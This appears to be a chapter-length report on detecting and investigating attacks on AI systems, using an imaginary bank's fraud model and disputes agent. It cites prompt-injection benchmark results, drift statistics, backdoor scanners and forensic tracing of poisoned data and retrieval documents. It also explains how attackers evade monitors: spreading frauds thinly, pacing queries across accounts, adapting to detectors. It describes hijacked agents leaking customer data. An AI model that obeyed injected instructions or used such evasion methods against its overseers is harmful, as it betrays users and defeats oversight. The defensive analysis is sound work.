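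The same thing can happen without an attacker. If an agent handles each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Real errors may be less independent, because an agent bases later steps on earlier results, and Xu and colleagues note that small early mistakes can grow over a long task. An investigator who finds an unjustified refund has to work out whether someone planted the false approval or the first agent misread a legitimate email, because both would leave the same summary and the same payment.

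### How often attacks succeed

The largest independent test was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no clue in the agent's final response. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

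These percentages include attempts participants made while still working out what to do, so a criminal who reuses a finished attack could succeed more often. However, the total may exaggerate the variety of the attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research suggesting that a large collection can contain the same attack many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

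More recent models did better on a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic published the results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on how the company tested the model. Schneier (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

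| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic helped build the test and ranks its own models first on it, so an independent replication would be valuable. The benchmark also used prewritten attacks, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the target model.

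Attacks are more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some attacks keep failing however often the attacker repeats them. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the gap between 63% and 2.0% does not measure progress from one model to the next.

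The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios testing Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

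Buyers can't always compare how well suppliers' models resist prompt injection. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four uses of Opus 4.8, including coding and browsing. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported few failures for GPT-5.6 when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but more when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. The results for tools and outside content are the relevant ones for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

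An organisation's chance of suffering a breach also depends on how many attacks arrive and what the agent can do. If the bank's agent ran on Opus 5 and received 1,000 emails as effective as the benchmark's attacks, a 0.2% success rate would mean about two hijackings. Sending 1,000 emails costs a fraudster almost nothing. The permissions that the bank gave the agent determine whether those hijackings expose one cardholder's transactions or a whole database.

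## Why monitoring misses these failures

A bank can limit the damage from a hijacked agent or a poisoned model only after somebody notices the problem. Its engineers can watch server dashboards, run statistical tests on the data and check samples of decisions. These checks can all work properly and still miss an attack, often because the attack changes too few decisions to stand out from the model's ordinary mistakes.

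### Four things to measure

| Measurement | Example at the bank | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Response times and error codes | Crashes, overload, a flood of queries | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Input drift | Payment amounts this week compared with last month | A broken data feed, new kinds of customer, a very large attack | A few altered payments, or a fault inside the model |
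| Output drift | The share of payments that the model declines | A sudden jump in approvals or refusals | Errors that are rare or cancel each other out |
| True accuracy | The share of decisions that later prove wrong | Any widespread loss of accuracy, whatever the cause | Recent errors, rare errors and copying of the model |

These measurements don't always change together. In December the bank's customers buy more presents, so the inputs drift, but the model may handle the new payments well. Criminals might also start using stolen cards for the kind of small grocery purchase that used to be almost always genuine. More of the model's approvals would then be wrong, but the payments and scores would look the same as before, so only ground-truth labels would reveal the errors.

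Monitoring output drift can also miss an attack when its errors cancel out. If an attack gets 200 fraudulent payments approved and 200 legitimate ones declined, the share of declined payments stays the same.

### Labels that arrive late or never

True accuracy is the most useful of the four measurements and usually the slowest. Suppose an attack starts on 1 June and lets through 200 extra frauds a day, and a tenth of the victims dispute the charge within a week. By 8 June there have been 1,400 extra frauds, but the bank knows of at most 140. Because it records undisputed payments as genuine, its latest weeks always look better than they were. Engineers can correct for this by comparing the first week of disputes for June with the first week for May, which gives an earlier warning but uses only a tenth of the eventual labels.

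The bank never learns whether some payments were fraudulent, especially those it declined. It could approve a small random share of the payments that the model would decline and see which turn out to be fraudulent, but this would let some extra fraud through.

An attacker may also control the labels, as the criminal did with his undisputed gift-card orders. A thief who takes three dollars from each card may never prompt a dispute.

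The bank can pay investigators to label payments instead of waiting. If each case takes five minutes, labelling 1,000 payments a day would take about ten people working full time and still cover only a small fraction of the bank's payments.

### A test for drift

Drift tests need no labels, which is their main attraction. With a two-sample test, engineers check whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the statistic

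*Z* = sup_z |*F_p*(*z*) − *F_q*(*z*)|.

If the engineers are testing payment amounts, *F_p*(*z*) is the share of last month's payments that were for *z* dollars or less, and *F_q*(*z*) is the same share for today's payments. The "sup" means the largest gap between the two shares at any amount. If 60% of last month's payments were for $50 or less but only 52% of today's are, *Z* is at least 0.08. With 1,000 payments in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so the test would raise an alarm.

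A small attack can't produce such a gap. If an attacker alters 200 payments out of a million, the two curves can move apart by at most 0.0002, however strange the altered payments are. With a million payments in each sample, the alarm threshold is about 0.0019, nearly ten times as large. The bank would need about 92 million payments, or three months of traffic, in each sample to lower the threshold to 0.0002. Ordinary changes in shopping would set off the alarm long before the samples grew that large.

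Payments have many features, and engineers can test each one separately. To avoid a pile of chance alarms, they can divide the significance level by the number of tests, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. Another option is to test all the features together with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a function *κ* that measures how similar two payments are, and compares averages:

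MMD² = average *κ*(old, old) + average *κ*(new, new) − 2 × average *κ*(old, new).

If the old and new payments come from the same source, a new payment resembles an old one about as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of these methods. They altered the test images in two standard collections of small images and recorded how often each method detected the change. The alterations included noise, rotation, removing some of the images of one class, and adversarial changes made with a simple gradient method. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output scores, so it tested for output drift. Anyone with a classifier that gives scores already has most of this detector.

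The method still needed a lot of data or a large alteration. It detected 47% of all the alterations with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. It detected only 54% of the small alterations, even with 10,000 images. When an alteration affected only a tenth of the images, the detection rate was 54% with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. A tenth is 500 times the share of payments that the bank's attacker alters.

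The drift test detected adversarial images better than one might expect, with 90% detection at 10,000 images, but nobody had designed those images to escape it. Rabanser and colleagues write that they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks, because it is easy to change the inputs without changing the summary that the test uses.

An alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. The tests found a difference between the original training and test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly divided. Many of the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier.

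To separate harmful drift from harmless drift, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old data from new, then checked the original model's answers on the images most confidently classified as new. They needed labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The bank could do the same with its strangest payments to learn quickly whether a change in shopping habits makes its model less accurate. It would learn less about an attacker who makes his payments look ordinary, because they would not be among the payments checked.

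### Estimating accuracy without labels

Later researchers have tried to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. The simplest method uses the model's confidence. If 2% of payments with a score of 0.02 are in fact fraudulent, the bank can expect two errors in every 100 payments it approves at that score. It can add up these expected errors over a day to estimate the day's error rate without waiting for disputes.

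Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence differently, by setting a threshold. Suppose a model was right on 95% of some labelled cases. Their method finds the confidence level that 95% of those cases exceeded, then measures the share of new cases that exceed it. If only 90% do, the estimated accuracy is 90%. Its estimates were considerably more accurate than those of earlier methods on their benchmarks, but they also show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about how the data have changed. Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, assume covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

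Estimating a model's errors from its confidence scores is unreliable under an evasion attack, because the attacker manipulates those scores. If a thief adjusts 200 frauds until the model gives each a score of 0.02, this method adds four expected errors to the day's total, when the model has actually made 200. The estimates are useful for ordinary drift, where nobody is trying to make the model confident and wrong.

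### Two hundred extra errors in a million

Even perfect labels don't help much if the bank looks only at its overall error rate. Suppose its model makes 1,000,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20,000. An attacker causes 200 more errors, so the rate rises to 2.02%. The number of randomly chosen decisions that the bank has to label in order to notice is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.842√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))) / (*p₁* − *p₀*)]²,

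where *p₀* is 0.02 and *p₁* is 0.0202. The figure 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The figure 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of an alarm if the rise is real. The answer is about 3 million labelled decisions. At 1,000 labels a day, that takes more than eight years.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the bank knows its normal error rate exactly and that the rate never changes. If the bank has to estimate that rate from another sample of the same size, it needs about 6 million labels in each sample. And if the rate varies between 1.9% and 2.1% with the seasons, as it easily might, the bank won't be able to distinguish a rise of 0.02 points from the usual variation.

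The bank needs far fewer labels to detect the attack if it measures the error rate separately for the payments under attack. Suppose the 200 errors all fall among 2,000 late-night gift-card orders, of which the model normally gets 40 wrong. The error rate for those orders rises from 2% to 12%. The bank then needs only about 35 labelled orders, and it can raise the alarm if the model got three or more of them wrong. It may not need extra labels. A random sample of 1,000 payments a day contains about two of these orders, so 35 would accumulate in less than three weeks, whereas detecting the attack from the overall average would take eight years with the same sample.

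Knowing which groups to check is difficult. If the bank tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level, about 50 will trigger false alarms, and a stricter threshold requires more labels from each group. The bank can narrow the search to payments a thief would want to make, such as those for goods that are easy to resell or those from recently opened accounts. Payments that score just below the limit are also worth checking, because a thief who keeps adjusting a payment until it goes through will often stop there.

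An attacker who understands this can spread his frauds thinly over many groups. That makes him harder to find, but it may cost him money, because he has to give up some of the most profitable kinds of purchase.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A bank could try to catch each attack individually, using a detector that inspects every payment. Suppose the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal payments. On a day with 200 attacks among a million payments, it catches 190 attacks but also flags 9,998 of the 999,800 normal payments.

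The chance that a flagged payment is an attack is therefore 190/(190 + 9,998), or about 1.9%. An investigator would clear more than 50 honest customers for each attack found. Checking the day's alarms at five minutes each would take about 850 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.019% of normal payments, roughly one in 5,000.

Large numbers of false alarms can also hide the real ones. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. Several studies describe analysts who spend so much time ruling out false alarms that they risk overlooking real threats, although one found that analysts did not see false alarms as their main problem.

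Handing the alarms to a language model may reduce the problem of false alarms but create a problem of missed attacks. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who had all used language models. As these practitioners delegated more to the models, their concern shifted from false alarms to the possibility that a model might wrongly dismiss an attack and nobody would check it again. Most rejected using language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

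The detector becomes much more useful if the bank runs it only where attacks are common. Among the 2,000 gift-card orders, it would catch the same 190 attacks and flag 18 of the 1,800 normal orders. More than nine in ten alarms would then be real, even though the detector's accuracy hasn't changed. This again depends on the bank guessing correctly where the attacks are.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

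The 95% in that example applies only if attackers don't react to the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs and got past all ten with attacks that took the detector into account. Several methods had looked strong mainly because their inventors had tested them on attacks designed for an undefended model.

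A theoretical result also casts doubt on strong claims about detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a model with a detector correctly classifies or flags every input changed by up to some size *ε*, and doesn't flag the unaltered original. It could then be used to build a classifier that withstands changes up to *ε*/2.

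1. Take an input that an attacker may have altered by up to *ε*/2.
2. Search all the inputs within *ε*/2 of it for one that the detector does not flag. The unaltered original is within that distance, so there is always at least one.
3. Return the model's answer for the input found. It lies within *ε* of the original, and the detector did not flag it, so the answer must be correct.

Researchers have worked on robust classifiers for years with limited success, and anyone who claims to have built an excellent detector is in effect claiming to have solved much of that problem too. Tramèr examined what the claimed results of 13 published detectors would imply about classifiers. For 11 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, which suggests that the claims were overstated.

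The search in the proof's second step could take an impossibly long time, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector that works better than any fast classifier. The theorem also covers only changes that stay within a measurable distance of some original input, so it doesn't apply to a phishing email written from scratch.

The best evidence for language models is experimental. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its own rules). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero.

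These researchers generally knew a lot about the defences they were attacking and could attack them repeatedly. The bank's thief may not know that a detector exists or which payment it flagged. How much he can learn depends partly on how the bank responds. If the detector blocks each suspicious payment immediately, he can tell after every attempt whether it was flagged. If the bank lets some flagged payments through and investigates them later, he learns more slowly, but the bank accepts some losses in the meantime. If anyone can download the detector, he can test his methods on his own copy first.

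### Canaries, query patterns and backdoor scans

Some checks look for specific problems and don't depend on average accuracy. A canary input is a test case with a known answer that engineers regularly send through the live system. The bank could submit the same 500 old payments, whose labels are settled, every hour. If a score changes between Monday and Saturday and nobody has deployed a new version, something has altered the model, the server or the way the payment reaches them.

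Canaries don't help against evasion or copying, and they would miss a backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger. They can reveal poisoning if they include some past frauds involving gift cards at night, because Monday's newly poisoned model will approve those payments when it should decline them. With only typical payments as canaries, the results will look normal.

Query-pattern monitoring tracks each customer or account over time. One declined payment means little, but 40 attempts on one card, each a few dollars below the last, look like someone searching for the limit. Monitoring can also reveal an attacker who sends unusually varied queries to copy a model. It suits attacks that need many attempts and can raise an alarm before the attacker has finished.

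Attackers can get around monitoring by sending queries more slowly or from more accounts. The credit-risk model mentioned earlier took 1,150 queries to copy, which 115 accounts could send in batches of ten. An attacker who already has a copy of a model can test payments on it offline and submit only the finished one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng et al., 2023) studied systems that remember past queries and reject new ones that are too similar. Adapting the attacks to these rejections raised their success rate from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets.

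Backdoor scanning examines the model itself before or during use. In 2026 Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the right queries can make a model reproduce parts of those examples. The scanner then looks for fragments that produce unusual patterns inside the model and in its output, and tries to reconstruct the trigger. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

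The scanner is an improvement for an organisation that downloads an open model. But it needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model through an interface has to rely on the supplier to run it. It also works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, different each time, would be harder to find. And a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues have constructed undetectable backdoors for simple networks.

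### Three faults at Anthropic

A company with extensive expertise can take weeks to find a fault that nobody is trying to hide. In August and September 2025, three separate faults, none involving an attacker, made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September and completed on the company's own platform by 16 September | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and for 16% in the worst hour |
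| A wrong server setting corrupted the output | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| A software bug disrupted the choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The model sometimes failed to consider the most probable word |

The first fault lasted 30 days before engineers began to deploy a fix. It started small, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it much worse on 29 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too.

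Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The third fault affected several models, and the company discovered the problem with Opus 3 through later user reports. It added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing there that engineers had found the root causes.

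Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try out changes by hand, and released new versions to small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem. Anthropic also admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

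A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the first fault. Suppose a model normally passes 80% of test questions, and a question sent to the wrong server is 25 percentage points less likely to pass. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the overall pass rate falls by 0.2 points. With the same kind of test as in the bank's example, engineers would need about 250,000 questions to detect that fall. The 25-point drop is an assumption, but a smaller drop would require more questions. If the evaluations ran on separate servers, they would have missed the fault however many questions they included. The company has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

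The third fault was hard to diagnose even after engineers knew something was wrong. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault's behaviour changed when they turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault by accident. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

The second fault left a clear sign, Thai characters in an English answer, and was the first of the three to end. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters. An attacker would presumably avoid leaving anything so easy to search for.

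### Ten households under attack

Anthropic learned of its faults from users, and many of the organisations described earlier also rely on users to complain. A British field study suggests which attacks people are likely to notice. In early 2023, ten households installed a smart radiator valve and an app called Squid, which learned how warm they liked a room at different energy prices. *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports how well the households detected simulated attacks on Squid, and *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacks worked.

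After three weeks of normal use, each household faced six attacks over four weeks, two of each type. All were meant to make the room colder.

| Attack | What the researchers did | How many households noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | Entered 40 false temperature settings in 20 minutes, all visible in the app's log | All ten |
| Concealed poisoning | Entered the same settings over an hour and hid them from the log | All ten, with one attack missed |
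| Evasion | Tripled the energy prices shown to the model for five hours | Five, of which three noticed both attacks |

The households did well against poisoning but caught only eight of the 20 evasion attacks. The model worked correctly during the evasion attacks. It had learned to save energy when prices were high, and the attacks gave it high prices. Nobody had entered a strange setting, and the effect ended when prices returned to normal, so a family out for the afternoon would have found little sign of the attack.

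Two more households saw the low temperatures and decided this was how the AI normally behaved when energy was expensive. McAreavey and colleagues quote one participant who missed the evasion attacks: "I guess I detected what I expected." Another relied on the log and looked only for changes he hadn't made himself, a method that would catch only simple poisoning. Half of the households also reported one or two attacks that had not happened, although a separate troubleshooting tool helped them rule these out.

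These households had advantages that few users have. The researchers had told them that attacks were coming, demonstrated one in their living rooms, offered £10 for each attack diagnosed, and timed the attacks for hours when people said they would be home. Nearly all the participants had a university education, and all were confident with technology. Ten households are too few for a reliable detection rate, but people without the training, warning or reward would probably have noticed less. A cold room is also easier to notice than a payment that the bank should have declined, because the people affected can feel the cold.

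## Finding out what happened

The false reports in the radiator study show that a suspicion still has to be investigated. At the imaginary bank, a clerk notices on a Wednesday that eleven cardholders have disputed large gift-card orders with the same shop. All eleven orders came late at night, and the fraud model approved every one. A criminal may have poisoned the model or found a way past it. But shopping habits may also have changed, or a software fault may be giving the model the wrong time of day. The bank also rents a risk rating for each merchant from a supplier, which may have changed its own model without notice.

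Retraining will replace the model on Sunday night, so the engineers first copy the model, its training data, its settings and the logs to storage that nobody can edit.

### Attack, drift, fault or update

The engineers need each payment's input exactly as the model received it, including the supplier's rating. They also need pinned versions, which are exact copies of the model, code and settings that ran on a given date. They replay the eleven payments on the version that ran that night, score them again with an older model, look for anything the payments have in common, and list what changed before the first bad approval.

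| Result | What it suggests | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The replay gives a different score from the log | A server fault, or something that altered the input on its way to the model | That the cause was an accident, since an intruder can alter a server too |
| The replay gives the same score | The saved version produced the approval | That the model is sound, because a poisoned model also repeats its answers |
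| The supplier now rates the same shop differently | The supplier's model or data changed | That the change caused the approvals, unless the old rating reverses them |
| An older model declines the payments | Retraining changed the answer | Poisoning, because honest new data can do the same |
| An older model also approves them | Evasion, drift or an old fault | That the data are clean, because the poison may be older than both versions |
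| The payments share an account, a source or a possible trigger | A targeted attack | Malice, because a bug in one shop's data feed also affects one group |
| Data or settings changed just before the first error | A cause worth testing | That this change was responsible, because others may have happened that day |

Suppose the replayed scores match the log, the supplier's rating has not changed, and the model from three weeks ago declines all eleven payments. The list of changes shows that fifteen undisputed gift-card orders with that shop have since entered the training data. The engineers retrain a copy of the model without those fifteen orders, and the copy declines the payments. If the result holds over several training runs, the orders caused the approvals.

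The fifteen rows still don't show that anyone meant harm. A school that bought raffle prizes late at night could have left the same rows. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, for example records showing that the buyer opened several accounts that week or shares a phone number with someone who later used the stolen cards.

### Blast radius

The bank also has to establish the blast radius, meaning everything the incident has affected. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe how, with ransomware, responders look for other machines connected to the infected one. They expect this step to be harder for machine learning, because models are so closely tied to other production systems that a failure in one can have unintended consequences elsewhere.

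The bank's fraud score may go to a system that sets credit limits, a team that closes suspicious accounts and a monthly report to managers. If their records include the score but not the version of the model that produced it, nobody can later tell which decisions relied on the poisoned version.

Engineers can use the older model to rescore every payment made since the poisoned model went live, then list the payments where the two disagree. The list will include some cases where the poisoned model was right, and it will omit mistakes that both models made.

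The damage can also reach later models, because undisputed frauds enter the next training set as genuine payments. If the bank trains on the last 26 weeks of payments, the criminal's fifteen orders eventually drop out, but by then the model may have approved dozens of similar frauds that nobody disputed, and later models can learn the same pattern from those. Deleting the original fifteen rows would leave the later ones in place. If another company buys the bank's scores to train its own model, the bank may have no way of checking that model.

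An agent's effects can be even harder to list, because some happen after the agent has stopped. Cline's unauthorised release came eight days after the company removed its agent, so even a complete record of the agent's actions would not have included it.

Warning other organisations requires knowing which of them use the same component. Bieringer and colleagues' scheme for describing incidents therefore records the exact version of the model, its intended use and the point in the supply chain where the weakness arose. The standards body ETSI has adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

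### Which evidence to collect

In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues asked what investigators should examine after an attack on a model. They suggested the model file, the queries the model had scored, the training data, the architecture, the telemetry, the hardware and the other software on the machine, but did not say which of these to examine for each kind of attack.

The evidence investigators need depends on the type of attack. For evasion, they need the altered input, the score the model gave it and the account's earlier attempts, and for extraction, the query history. For poisoning, they need the training data and a record of where each row came from. If the target was an agent, they need the whole sequence of steps it took.

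How to collect the evidence depends on where the model runs. The bank can copy its fraud model from its own servers, but it can't copy the rented language model behind its disputes agent, so it has to save the requests, the responses and whatever version name the supplier provides. If a model runs on customers' phones, some of the evidence may exist only there.

An organisation can find gaps in its records before an incident. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend carrying out the attacks that would hurt the organisation most and checking that each one leaves traces an analyst can follow back to the attack. The 43% of ISACA's respondents who were highly confident they could explain a serious incident could test that confidence this way.

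### How to trace poisoned training data

The bank's engineers found the fifteen rows because they already suspected gift cards. Without that clue, they would have had to search the whole training set, and testing every combination of rows would have taken far too long. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a single misclassified input.

1. For each training example, calculate how the numbers in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to know nothing about it. Poisoned examples tend to produce similar changes.
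2. Use these results to divide the examples into two groups.
3. Make a copy of the model and train it briefly to "unlearn" one group, so that it gives every possible answer equal probability for those examples but keeps its answers for the rest.
4. Check whether the copy still makes the original mistake at least as confidently. If it does, that group was not responsible, and the search can drop it.
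5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no further group can be dropped.

Let *F* be the original model, *F*⁻ the copy, *xₐ* the misclassified input and *yₐ* the wrong answer. The test in step 4 is

*ℓ*(*F*(*xₐ*), *yₐ*) ≥ *ℓ*(*F*⁻(*xₐ*), *yₐ*),

where *ℓ* is the loss, which is low when the model gives the wrong answer confidently. In one experiment with a backdoored image classifier, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence in the wrong answer. When the copy unlearned an innocent group, the loss fell to 0.02, or about 98% confidence. When it unlearned a poisoned group, the loss rose to 6.91, or about 0.1%.

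The confidence rises in the first case because poison makes up a larger share of what remains. Shan and colleagues prove a version of this. Let *b* be the clean share of the training data before a group's removal and *b′* the share afterwards, and let *L* and *L*⁻ be the model's average loss on attack inputs before and after. If each model fits its data as well as possible, then

(*b* − *b′*)(*L* − *L*⁻) ≥ 0.

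So if removing the group lowers the loss, *b′* is at most *b*, and the remaining data are at least as poisoned as before. A second proof covers models trained on a finite sample, but it assumes a convex loss. Deep networks do not have one, so the evidence for them is experimental.

Shan and colleagues tested their method for finding poisoned training examples against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics card. An older technique, which estimates each example's influence separately, achieved less than 69% on a small dataset and had not finished on a large one after 15 days with four graphics cards.

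The method can also help tell poisoning from other causes. An evasion attack or an ordinary mistake depends on fine details of the whole model, so unlearning either group should disturb it. If the first round clears neither group, the method rules out poisoning. In a test with four evasion attacks and a sample of ordinary errors, it correctly ruled out poisoning in every case.

Attackers who know the method can try to disguise their data. When Shan and colleagues made poisoned examples resemble clean ones, the attack stopped working while the method could still trace it. In another test, they added 10,000 harmless-looking examples to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean groups. The share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, and the attack then succeeded only 21% of the time. The method still worked well, though the 5.7-point drop contradicts the paper's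 overview, which gives the worst loss of accuracy as under 4%.

These results depend on investigators having the model, the complete training set and the exact input that went wrong, and on no more than half of the data being poisoned. The bank meets these conditions only if it kept the data for each weekly version, and a customer who rents a model normally can't meet them. Three of the six attacks poisoned a tenth of the training data, whereas the bank's criminal added fifteen rows to a million. The method may therefore be less accurate on the bank's data, which also differ from the images and malware used in the tests.

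### How to trace a poisoned document

Many organisations connect a language model to a collection of documents instead of retraining it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the collection for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's context. An attacker who can edit one document may be able to alter the answer without changing the model.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a wrong answer a user has reported. The system retrieves the five most relevant texts and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It removes the texts that are, searches again, and repeats this until five texts pass. In tests with three attacks and three sets of questions, it judged at least 97.4% of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2% of the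 poisoned ones. A simpler approach, asking the model to explain which texts it had used, missed up to a third of the poisoned texts.

Instructions hidden in the texts might also mislead the language model that judges them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to each poisoned text saying that the text led to the correct answer, and in another test they inserted the correct answer itself. The system still judged at least 96.4% of the texts correctly. It can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because it needs a specific wrong answer to look for.

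After removing the suspect texts, investigators can ask the original question again. If the wrong answer persists, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it, but a poisoned text that the system missed could still be producing that answer. If the answer changes, the removed texts probably contributed to the error, though one of them may contain an employee's honest mistake rather than an attack. The judging model can flag such a mistake as poison because its instructions are to ignore whether a text is correct.

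*Who Taught the Lie?* also presents a system for tracing poisoned texts, which adjusts how many texts it examines.

That 2025 system and the one by Zhang and colleagues both identify whole texts, although the harmful part may be a single sentence. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the exact words. Their method logs the passages the model received, then hides parts of them and asks the question again to see which parts the wrong answer depends on. An organisation could then remove one false sentence from a long manual and keep the rest. The method works only if the organisation saved the passages when the model received them, because someone may have edited the documents since.

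### From the data to a culprit

Finding poisoned data does not reveal who planted it. In conventional cyberattacks, investigators compare the attacker's servers, tools and habits with those of known groups. Siva Kumar and colleagues did not know how this method would apply to attacks on machine learning systems, and the question is still largely open.

Shan and colleagues' method can connect poisoned rows to a data vendor or a breached server only if the organisation has reliable records of where each row came from. They warn of false flags, in which an attacker designs a misclassification so that the method traces it to an innocent supplier. They want a person to confirm the findings before anyone takes lasting action.

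Researchers have come closer to identifying the source of an attack in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Jia, Fang and colleagues look for the participants responsible (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2025). But even a correctly identified participant may be a victim whose device someone else controls.

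### What to record for an agent

The access records for the bank's disputes agent showed only permitted actions, so nobody could tell from them why it sent a cardholder's transactions to a stranger. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on the views of 23 experts to list what investigators would need. The table groups the main items on their list and applies them to the fraudster's email of 3 March and the leak on 14 April.

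| Record | What it should contain | What it could show at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Everything that users and agents wrote to each other, and the model's reasoning text | Whether an employee asked for the transactions |
| Context | All the text the model received, with its source | That the instruction came from the merchant's email |
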